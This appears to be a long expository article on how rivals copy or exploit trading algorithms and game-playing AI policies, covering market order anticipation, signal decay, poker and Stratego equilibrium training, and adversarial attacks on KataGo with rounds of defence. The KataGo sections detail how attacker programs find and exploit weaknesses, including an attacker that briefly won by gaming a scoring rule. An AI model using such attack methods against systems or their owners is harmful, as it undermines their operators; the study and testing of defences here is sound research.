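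The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses the term "order anticipation" for detecting a large buyer or seller without breaching a duty or misusing confidential information. Yang and Zhu write that most people accept, if reluctantly, that this is legal. But some rivals have better sources than public data. A 2019 study by Di Maggio and colleagues found evidence that brokers sometimes tell their best clients about other clients' informed orders, and that the clients they tell then profit by trading in the same direction.

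### How fast traders respond to large orders

van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, studied 5,136 orders that four large institutional investors placed in Swedish shares between January 2011 and March 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million, took a little over four hours and consisted of 156 smaller trades. At that time the exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade, so the researchers could follow ten of Europe's largest high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast programs and try to end each day with almost no holdings.

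At first these firms took the other side of the orders, as market makers normally do. If an order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched to trading in the same direction as the investor and built their own position. This suggests that they needed time to recognise a large order, as in Yang and Zhu's model. The average order had finished by then, so many investors probably avoided this competition.

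To check whether the fast traders were just reacting to market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld compared these periods with similar ones in which none of the four investors was trading. The switch in direction did not appear there. When the firms' trading alongside an order was one standard deviation heavier, the order cost $4,480 more, about 0.2% of the average order, and the firms' gross profit was $850 higher.

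These figures don't establish that the fast traders caused the extra cost. They mostly joined orders from investors with good information, and the price would probably have moved against those investors anyway. Van Kervel and Menkveld make no causal claim, and they point out that human brokers could see their clients' orders directly, so the problem may have been worse before electronic trading.

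A Canadian rule change allowed a more direct test. In April 2012 the regulator began charging traders for each message they sent to an exchange, including changes and cancellations, which particularly affected high-frequency traders. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, analysed about 1.2 million institutional trades from January 2012 to June 2013. Fast traders' daily messages fell by about 20%. The price impact of large trades fell by about 15% overall and by about 28% for investors with the best trading records.

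The change also led fast traders to widen their spreads, which added about 0.03% to the cost of a trade. On balance, trades smaller than roughly $2 million became more expensive, while larger ones became cheaper. The comparison has only three months of data from before the new charge, so other changes around the same time could have affected the results.

Fast traders can also compete with an investor without trying to exploit its plans. A market maker that sells shares to a large buyer, for example, may have to buy replacements while that buyer is still in the market. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute about two-thirds of the competition to this kind of inventory management and one-third to back-running, so detection can't explain all of the price impact that disappeared after April 2012. Still, they found that recent price changes and imbalances between buying and selling helped predict large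 institutional trades. Fast traders could have used the same public data to detect an order without knowing which algorithm was carrying it out.

### Announcing a trade in advance

Some investors announce their trades in advance, even though detection is so costly. Admati and Pfleiderer explained this practice, known as "sunshine trading", with a model in 1991. Market makers charge more when they fear that a trader knows something they don't. An investor who only needs to rebalance a portfolio can reduce that fear by announcing the trade, since somebody with valuable private information would normally hide it. The announcement also gives people who want to trade in the opposite direction time to prepare.

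In the earlier example, suppose an announcement attracts holders who will sell 60,000 shares to the fund as it buys. Only the other 40,000 shares push up the price, so the fund's purchase raises it by 4 cents instead of 10, and the total cost of price impact falls from $5,000 to $2,000. If a rival still buys 20,000 shares first, that cost rises to $4,000, which is less than the $5,000 the fund would have paid by trading in secret with no rival.

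Institutions often trade the same share in opposite directions at the same time. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 institutional orders in Finnish shares in 2007. While an average order was under way, other institutions' orders in the opposite direction accounted for 17.3% of all trading in that share, and orders in the same direction for 8.2%. An investor that keeps its order secret may never find these counterparties.

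In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, if the other large traders have enough unused capacity, they compete to buy the forced seller's shares as soon as they hear of the sale, and the price rises. If they have little capacity left, they sell before the forced seller does. With three large traders, one of them in difficulty, the other two sell first if they are already using at least half of their capacity.

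A large oil fund makes big trades every month on a predictable schedule to replace futures contracts that are about to expire. Bessembinder and colleagues studied these trades in 2016 and found little sign of predation. In their theoretical model, as Korajczyk and Murphy describe it, predictable trades can still become more expensive if rivals time their own trades precisely enough. However, the fund's trades reveal nothing about its view of the oil price, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to an investor whose orders contain valuable information.

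### What happens after a strategy is published

A rival who knows the rule behind a strategy can follow it too. Suppose a trader's model correctly predicts that a share is 10 cents too cheap. With the same price impact as before, the trader can buy 100,000 shares before the price reaches its correct level, for a profit of $5,000. If a rival with the same model has already bought 50,000 shares, only 5 cents of the gap remain, and the trader can buy only 50,000 shares, for a profit of $1,250. By trading first, the rival has taken three-quarters of the profit without finding any mistake in the strategy.

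Academic journals provide a large test of this, because they regularly publish signals that would have predicted past share returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 such signals from 80 studies. For each signal, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares ranked highest and betting against the fifth ranked lowest. The average monthly return was 0.582% during the original study's sample period, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication.

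After adjusting for differences between signals, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. The first drop came before publication and partly reflects signals that had worked only by luck. They attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the signals from the published research. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and returns fell further for signals that were cheap to trade on, both of which fit this explanation.

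Later researchers disagreed about how much of the fall comes from copying:

- *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) attributes only about 12 points of a 50% decline to luck in the original results. The full decline took about ten years, whereas a lucky result should disappear almost as soon as new data arrive. The other 38 points are a real fall in expected returns, but that doesn't prove that copying caused it.
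- *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 signals and found that measures of how easily traders could exploit them added little to its predictions of decay. The publication date was the best predictor. Signals had also become more complex over time, which suggests that researchers were searching harder and finding more accidental patterns.
- *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) looked at signals whose returns are supposedly a reward for taking risks. These should survive publication, since knowing about a risk doesn't make people more willing to bear it. They actually declined more than the others, although there were only 36 of them and the difference was barely significant.

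Publication therefore probably reduces returns, but the 32-point estimate of its effect is disputed. Even after worldwide disclosure, the average signal remained profitable before trading costs.

### Jane Street and Millennium

Private trading firms try hard to avoid this kind of disclosure. In February 2024 two traders, Doug Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left the US trading firm Jane Street for the hedge fund Millennium Management. In April Jane Street sued them and Millennium, alleging that the traders had taken an "immensely valuable" secret strategy with them.

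Jane Street's lawyers didn't want to reveal even the country where the strategy was used, because they feared competitors would start "picking apart" the details. The defendants' lawyers then accidentally disclosed in court that it involved options in India, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). The strategy's 2023 earnings of $1 billion also became public.

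Jane Street said that its profits from the strategy had fallen by 50% in March and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. It claimed that the two men had cost it more than $150 million in February and March. Schadewald replied that this was impossible because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street had taken too much risk.

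The gap between those figures weakens Jane Street's claim but doesn't disprove it. If Jane Street traded on a much larger scale than the two men, a small change in prices could have cost it far more than they earned. A single bad month could also have many causes. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reports that the defendants later argued Jane Street's India team had achieved record results in the months after the men left. Those profits might have been higher still without a competitor, but nobody outside the firms can tell because the court filings concealed the details of the strategy.

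The two sides also disagreed about whether the strategies were secret. Schadewald and Spottiswood said they relied on experience and public information, and the defence described the strategies as "textbook". Jane Street responded that if that were true, Millennium's other traders would already have been using them. It quoted a text message that Schadewald allegedly wrote before joining Millennium, which said that Millennium's traders "all do the same dumb strategies".

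The judge refused to stop the men from using the disputed strategy while the case continued, but later rejected Millennium's counterclaim that Jane Street had sued in bad faith. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal (2024). No court decided whether the men had taken the strategy or whether Jane Street had lost money as a result.

The lawsuit revealed how profitable Indian options were for Jane Street, which drew worldwide attention to the firm's trading in India. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 India's securities regulator ordered the seizure of $570 million in alleged "unlawful gains" from the firm, which disputed the findings.

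### When firms learn similar strategies independently

A rival may not need a leak if it has trained a similar program on similar data. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that two firms can use different kinds of model and still make the same trades, because both read similar prices and company filings and have similar goals. Each firm's program is then a rough, unintended copy of the other's policy.

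Financial researchers call it crowding when several funds hold the same shares. Like copying, crowding reduces profits, and it also makes forced sales more dangerous. If one fund has to sell, the falling price can force others to sell too. In August 2007, many funds that relied on similar computer models lost money this way within days.

Experiments with large language models show how similar independent programs can be. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured whether models got the same forecasting questions wrong. The correlation between their errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families, where 1 would mean identical errors. If N forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

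N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth only about 1.4, and ten different models about 2.2. A firm that uses a different model from its competitors is less predictable to them, but not by as much as it might expect.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in a simulated market. This similarity made prices more accurate when the models' shared reasoning was right, but caused harm when they had all received the same misinformation. A rival who could mislead one of these models could presumably mislead many at once.

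The effect of crowding on real returns so far is less clear. *AlphaAgent* (2025) tracked Alpha158, a widely used set of signals, on Chinese shares over five years. The correlation between the signals' predictions and later returns fell from 0.02–0.04 to almost zero. The researchers blame crowding, but they did not measure how many investors were using the signals. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that changes in risk, trading costs or chance can produce the same pattern.

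*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) tested crowding more directly by counting how many similar investment strategies firms had launched in the same year. Strategies with more competitors did not decline more on average. The strategies that declined most had been launched after an unusually good period for their type, which suggests that firms had mistaken a temporary run of good returns for a lasting one.

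Language models may also follow each other less than people do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which the models relied mostly on their own information and copied others less than human participants did. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their instructions. The survey found no study measuring herding among AI agents in a live market. Even agents that don't copy one another can make the same trade if their information and training are similar enough.

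## Training a policy to withstand a rival who knows it

An owner who can't rely on keeping a policy secret can try to make knowing it less useful to a rival. In a two-player zero-sum game, training can bring the policy close to an equilibrium strategy, so that even a rival who knew it fully would have almost nothing to gain. The owner can also look for attacks and train the policy to beat them. The strongest results for equilibrium training come from poker, and most of the evidence on training against attacks comes from Go.

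### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard method in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself many times. For each action at every decision it could face, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the mix of actions it actually used. It then plays only the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

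Suppose the program faces a bet with a certain hand and starts by folding, calling and raising with equal probability. Against the opponent's current strategy, folding is worth −1, calling 1 and raising −3, so the mix is worth −1. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy it used. The totals are now 0 for folding, 2 for calling and −2 for raising, so the program switches to calling every time. The opponent adapts, and in the next pass folding is worth −1, calling −2 and raising 0. Folding would have earned 1 more than calling, and raising 2 more, so the totals become 1, 2 and 0. The program now plays in proportion to these totals, folding a third of the time and calling the rest.

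The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by the chance of reaching it if the program had always chosen the actions that lead there. The weight therefore depends only on the cards and the opponent's choices.

If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither player's average strategy over all passes can fall short of the game's value by more than 2ε per game, whatever the opponent knows. The strategy from any single pass has no such guarantee and may be very easy to exploit.

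*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) used a faster variant, CFR+, to produce Cepheus, the limit hold'em program. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every pass, so the program returns sooner to an action that has just become useful. In the example, the total for raising would start the second pass at 0 instead of −2, and the program would then raise 40% of the time instead of never.

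*Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that computing a strategy for the game took 68 days on 4,800 processors. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives the strategy's exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A rival with a complete copy of the strategy would therefore win less than one big blind per thousand hands on average.

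### Solving the game again during play

No-limit hold'em is too large for this, so programs approximate an equilibrium of a simplified game in advance and then, during play, solve the part they have reached in more detail. Lisý and Bowling's attack exploited the grouping of similar hands, and the more detailed solving reduces the damage from that grouping.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested finer groupings of hands in a poker game small enough to compute an exact best response. With 200 groups, one method's exploitability was 14.68 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It fell to 3.96 with 2,000 groups and 0.55 with 30,000. This method is called "unsafe" because it assumes that the opponent has so far played the program's own estimated equilibrium, and an opponent who has played differently may be able to exploit it. Safe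 methods also require that the opponent not gain by steering the game into the part being solved.

Solving to the end of a hand still takes a lot of computation. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), the program looks ahead a limited distance, then lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. Exploitability fell as the opponent got more choices. In one test, solving to the end would have made the problem about 10,000 times larger.

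*DeepStack* uses estimated values at the point where its search stops, and comes with a formal guarantee. After d rounds of solving during play, the program's exploitability is at most

(d + 1) · k/√T + (2d + 1) · j · ε

T is the number of CFR passes in each round, ε is a limit on the error in the estimated values, and k and j are constants that depend on the game. Quadrupling T halves the first term. The second term doesn't shrink with more passes, and after ten rounds it is 21jε. The proof requires a limit on the error that always holds, but testing the estimates on sample positions measures only their error on those positions. An owner therefore can't use the formula to calculate how exploitable the program is in the full game.

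### Regularised self-play

Some games hide too much information for these methods. A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, but in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. Reinforcement learning through self-play handles this scale better, but it tends to cycle between strategies. A rock-paper-scissors learner that plays rock too often will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may be completely predictable at any moment. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of test games, notes that self-play makes such cycles worse because the learner produces its own training data.

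Regularisation counters this by penalising the policy for becoming too one-sided or changing too quickly. Magnetic mirror descent, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use to explain the idea, chooses the next policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π<sub>t</sub>)

The first term is the average value of the policy's actions. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, ρ is a reference policy, such as one that chooses every action with equal probability, and π<sub>t</sub> is the current policy. The coefficients α and η set the strength of the two penalties.

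Against the opponent who plays rock 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20% of the time, an ordinary learner moves towards always playing paper. If we ignore the last term for simplicity, the formula gives 44% paper, 29% rock and 27% scissors when α = 1, and 98% paper when α = 0.1. A strong penalty (a large α) therefore prevents wild swings, but in most games it also keeps the policy away from the equilibrium, because it pulls the policy towards equal odds, which are usually a poor way to play. Trainers often start with a strong penalty and weaken it gradually.

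Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods on Liar's Dice and on versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have millions of distinguishable situations but are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Across 7,000 training runs, three general-purpose reinforcement learning methods with stronger regularisation than usual did best, and the more specialised methods, including one based on CFR, did not beat them. The comparison included only one version of each specialised approach, and exploitability was probably still falling when training stopped.

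Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduced exploitability by more than a further 15% on three games of this kind, using about 5% more computation. An equilibrium policy keeps randomising even after training, so when a learner estimates an action's value from what happened next, the estimate includes luck from both players' later random choices. Fan and Farina's method averages over the possible choices, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying on the ones that came up.

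They also trained a no-limit hold'em program for 63 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Without any search, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot over a million hands. That is a good result for a program trained with so little computing power, but it doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit, because Slumbot can lose several big blinds per hand to an attacker.

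Fan and Farina cite proofs by Liu and colleagues that, in two-player zero-sum games, regularised self-play comes within any chosen distance of an equilibrium in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states. Stratego has so many states that these proofs do not make the calculation feasible. There is also no general convergence theorem for Fan and Farina's method when a neural network represents the policy.

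#### Stratego and Generals.io

According to *PokaiTrainer* (2026), the 2022 Stratego program DeepNash combined regularisation with self-play and reached expert level without searching during play. The best humans remained stronger until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

Ataraxos begins training with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduces both as it improves. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the regularisation too fast produced quick gains at first, but the policy then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves against them and uses the results to adjust its odds of choosing each move. This takes about 1.26 seconds per move. Training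 cost a few thousand dollars, and its main stage used about a five-hundredth as much computation as the earlier project.

The researchers tested Ataraxos in 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

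This is better evidence of robustness than an ordinary match, because Niemeijer had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. But 20 games are very few for finding them. KataGo's trouble with rings went unnoticed through years of public use, and the program that found it trained for more than 2,000 processor-days.

Longer public exposure gives people more chances to find an agent's weaknesses. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put their agent for a real-time strategy game on a public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. If any opponent found a reliable way to exploit it, this did not cost the agent first place. However, the results don't establish an upper limit on how much an opponent trained to exploit the agent could win.

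### Why self-play did not protect KataGo

Both Go players see the whole board, so an unbeatable Go policy would not need to randomise. Idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, also provably approach an equilibrium.

Fictitious play calculates an exact best response to the opponent's whole history of play, whereas KataGo improves its play by practising mostly against its current self. If neither player tries to surround a large ring, the network also gets few examples that would correct how it misjudges rings.

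Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair KataGo in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They suspect that playing an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way discourages exploration. The network can then settle on a method of judging groups that works in normal games but fails badly on ring-shaped groups.

### KataGo's added positions

Adversarial training adds examples of attacks that were missing from a policy's earlier training. In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions with the ring attack already under way. They added more positions as Go players found other versions of the attack, until a few tenths of a percent of games started this way. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, the change posed little risk to KataGo's normal play.

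Retraining KataGo largely protected it against the original attacker. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues found that their attacking program won none of 50 games when KataGo made 32 visits per move, and 119 of 2,050 when it made only one. They then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days against the retrained networks. Using a slightly different ring of stones, the attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 when it made 100,000.

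Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a network from December 2023, which had received over twice as much of this training. One new attacker used another version of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another, which they trained from an early version of the original attacker to encourage variety, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the attacker had arranged the board so that this capture would repeat an earlier position, which Go forbids. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survived. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman.

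KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker from May 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network for 293 processor-days. Although this was less than 1% of the 41,511 processor-days spent training the network, the attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

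These are the newest networks they tested. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network in the same month, and these win rates may not apply to it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developers had mostly been reacting to attacks that other people found. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by alternating between the two sides:

1. They trained KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest attacker and 82% against itself. The self-play games were there to preserve its ordinary strength.
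2. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker until it won often enough or had used up its computing budget.
3. They repeated this for nine rounds, keeping the games from earlier rounds in KataGo's training data.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it continued to do well against all the earlier ones. But it seldom reached a 100% win rate, even though a human amateur could beat these attackers almost every time.

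The ninth attacker, which the final version of KataGo had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without access to the versions of KataGo from earlier rounds, which an outside rival might also lack. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096.

These attacks all used a ring, but they differed in details such as its size and the shape of the attacker's stones inside it. A person who knows how to answer one version can answer them all, usually by capturing the stones inside before the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger.

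Finding the attacks took 5,114 processor-days over nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 used for the nine rounds of defence. A rival needs only one attack that works, but an owner who trains this way has to run the computation for both sides.

The training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both at 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the final version.

### A different kind of network

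KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's design might be at fault. The network is convolutional, so it evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. It may therefore learn to judge groups in a way that works locally but fails on a large ring of stones. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, using 563 processor-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays as well as the best humans.

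The transformer network had the same weakness as the convolutional ones. The original attacker, which had never encountered this network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness, which makes self-play a more likely cause. A much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better.

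The table gives the results of new attacks on all three defences. The last column compares the attacker's total training, including that of any earlier version it started from, with the training of the network it attacked.

| Defended network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
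| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
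| Nine rounds | Ring, outside attacker A | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, outside attacker B | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had received very little training by KataGo's standards. The network's total for the nine-round defence includes the training of the first eight attackers.

These defences made KataGo harder to exploit. The original attacker won 97% of its games against the unprotected network at 4,096 visits, and no later attacker matched that at the same setting. But attacking KataGo remained feasible under every defence for someone with a fraction of the owner's computing power.

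### Training against a population

Nine rounds produced nine rather similar attackers. Population methods try to provide more varied opponents. One of the best known is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which is based on an older algorithm called double oracle. It keeps a growing list of policies and repeats the following steps:

1. Play the policies on the list against one another and record the average results in a table.
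2. Treat the choice of policy as a game in its own right and find an equilibrium mixture for it.
3. Train a new policy to be a best response to that mixture, and add it to the list.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with "always rock", the first best response added is "always paper". Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-policy game is to choose paper every time, and the next best response is "always scissors". With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mix, so the process stops.

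If every best response is exact, the mixture's exploitability approaches zero as the list grows. But in a large game, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response. If it misses the ring attack, for example, the mixture can look safe when it isn't. Each addition to the list also requires a complete training run, and the method may need a great many runs.

PSRO did poorly in three of the five games in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. In one version of Hex, several settings reached an exact equilibrium, but only in some runs. The comparison covered only the original form of PSRO, which has dozens of variants.

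AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of current and past agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this league, or the population-based training that Czempin and Gleave studied in 2022, might produce more robust policies than self-play, but would use more compute. Tseng and colleagues think PSRO or DeepNash's method might automatically discover the ring attack and remove the weakness through training. Their results give some grounds for optimism, because teaching KataGo to beat any fixed attack took little compute. Training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might leave few gaps, but producing that collection would require ways to find attacks with much less compute.

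### What more search buys

An owner can also have the policy search more during play, which requires no retraining. The unprotected KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attacker at ten million visits per move. Extra search helped more after adversarial training, at least against some attacks. When the nine-round version went from 512 to 4,096 visits, the outside attackers' win rates against it fell from over 80% to about 5%. The ninth attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

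Search increases the computation needed to develop an attack, because every practice game takes longer. Most of the attackers in the table had trained only against networks making 512 visits or fewer. The attacks that stopped working at higher settings might have worked with more training. Others kept working at those settings, so a rival doesn't always need to practise at the owner's full search level.

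Extra search also makes a program stronger against ordinary opponents, so Tseng and colleagues compared the two effects. They measured how quickly each network's results improved with more search, first against a copy of itself with a fixed search level and then against the attackers. The networks needed more extra search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome their own copies.

### How to test a defence

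If a game is small enough, the owner should calculate the policy's exact exploitability. Otherwise, the most informative test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new attacker against it. Wins against old attackers don't show that the policy can withstand new ones. The December 2023 network never lost to the original ring attacker, but other attackers beat it most of the time.

One failed attack doesn't show that a policy is robust either. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers in the nine-round experiment did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, so those versions seemed robust. The ninth attacker then beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck refining a mediocre strategy. Even a long period without progress is weak evidence of safety, because the original ring attacker improved little for several hundred processor-days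 before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with search.

Starting attackers from different points in training improves the test. An attacker that starts with an existing exploit will often find a new version of it, as happened with the May 2024 network, while one that starts from an earlier point may discover something new, like the gift attack.

The tester should also check how the attacker wins. At one stage, the gift attacker had learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit, when the training software scored the unfinished board. This happened in 59% of its games until the researchers began counting such games as losses. Otherwise, they might have measured a flaw in their own software instead of one in KataGo.

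An attacker's win rate means little without knowing how much computing the attacker used. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a policy's robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against it, while using no more computing per move than the policy does. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on this figure, since a better method might need less. The required win rate should be above 50%, because a rival who has stolen the policy's weights can reach 50% just by playing a copy of the policy against it.

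They also propose a test based on human ability. A policy fails if, at any point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. All the defended Go programs fail, because an amateur would have captured the stones inside the ring or kept the two stones that KataGo gave away.

Finally, the owner should test the defended policy against the original, with both using the same amount of search, and against ordinary opponents. The nine-round version of KataGo was harder for a prepared rival to beat, but it would have lost more games to other opponents.

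## Hiding a policy, detecting exploitation and repairing the damage

KataGo remained beatable after every defence researchers tried, so a policy's owner should expect some weaknesses to survive training. The owner can still make the policy harder to study, watch for signs of exploitation, and repair the weaknesses that opponents find.

### Restricting queries

Limiting queries protects a policy only if the rival's attack needs more queries than the limit allows. In CartPole tests by Behzadan and Hsu, cutting the attacker's data to a fifth almost eliminated one attack on a policy but barely weakened another.

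Suppose a service allows each customer 100 queries a day. A rival that wants 5,000 answers needs 50 days with one account, but only one day with 50 accounts. So the owner has to detect linked accounts or make queries expensive. The limit works better if the owner also replaces the policy regularly, because some of the rival's early answers will be out of date by the time it has collected the rest.

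The owner can also return only the chosen action and hide the probabilities. If a poker service reveals that it would bluff with a certain hand 20% of the time, the rival learns this from one query. If it returns only "bet" or "check", the rival needs 1,600 repetitions to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. Hiding the probabilities gives little protection to a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation, and Chen and colleagues extracted policies from actions alone. Hiding them also deprives honest customers of information about how close a decision was.

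Behzadan and Hsu suggest making a policy's actions less consistent by choosing at random among those whose estimated value is within a fixed margin of the best. For example, if three Go moves have estimated winning chances of 60%, 59.5% and 52%, and the margin is one percentage point, the program picks randomly between the first two. The margin limits the loss per decision, but small losses can add up over a long game. Behzadan and Hsu did not test the idea, and they note that choosing a good margin requires knowing how the accuracy of a copied policy depends on the number of observations.

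### Policies that are hard to imitate

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, trained policies to mislead anyone who copied them. They trained two policies together on the task of reaching one corner of a 10-by-10 grid in as few steps as possible. At the start of each attempt, the policies' owner picked one at random and followed it to the end.

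An observer can record every position and move but can't see which policy is in use. A copy made by behavioural cloning therefore blends the two. In square s, it takes action a with probability

π<sub>clone</sub>(a | s) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p(i | s) π<sub>i</sub>(a | s)

where p(i | s) is the probability that policy i is in use when the agent is in that square. Training maximises

R(owner) − β · R(clone)

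where R is the average reward and β sets how much weight the owner gives to spoiling the copy. The two policies learned to take detours and, in a few squares, to stand still. The table compares them with an ordinary pair whose training Zhan and colleagues stopped early, so that it performed about as well.

| Pair of policies | Owner's average steps | Clone's average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to resist cloning | 16.2 | 44.3 |
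| Ordinary | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The owner's policies take about 7 more steps per attempt than the best possible policy, which takes about 9. The owner accepted this delay to make the clone 28 steps slower than its own policies. The clone learned from a million recorded steps, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its poor performance.

This protection depends on a fairly simple observer. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues gave the observer a network with memory that could use earlier moves to identify the policy in use, and the difference between the owner's results and the clone's became relatively small. They also excluded imitation methods that practise in the environment, because these can require a lot of resources, but Chen and colleagues used such a method to extract policies.

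A clone that performs badly may still help a rival beat the policy. The rival needs to predict the owner's moves, and the blend can give the right odds for each move even if following those odds is a very poor way to reach the corner. A policy that takes 80% longer than necessary would also seldom be viable in a competitive game.

### Concealing orders in a market

The owner of an execution algorithm can't keep its trades out of public data, but can make it harder for rivals to recognise them as parts of one order. One way is to vary their size and timing, which is worthwhile in Yang and Zhu's model of back-running when rivals' estimates are accurate enough.

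Randomising has a cost too. Suppose a fund buys 100,000 shares in ten purchases, each purchase raises the price by 1 cent per 10,000 shares, and the price recovers before the next one. Ten equal purchases cost $500 in price impact. If the fund instead buys 5,000 shares five times and 15,000 five times, in random order, the cost is $625. Random sizes are worthwhile only if they save the fund more than $125 by confusing rivals. Random timing carries a different risk, since the price may move while the fund waits.

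The fund can also send its order to a dark pool, a trading venue that does not display waiting orders. Dark pools often match buyers and sellers halfway between the public bid and ask. The order may wait a long time for a match, and the fund has to trust the venue's operator. In 2015 the US broker ITG paid $20.3 million to settle regulators' charges that it had run a secret trading desk using confidential information about customers' orders, including those in its dark pool.

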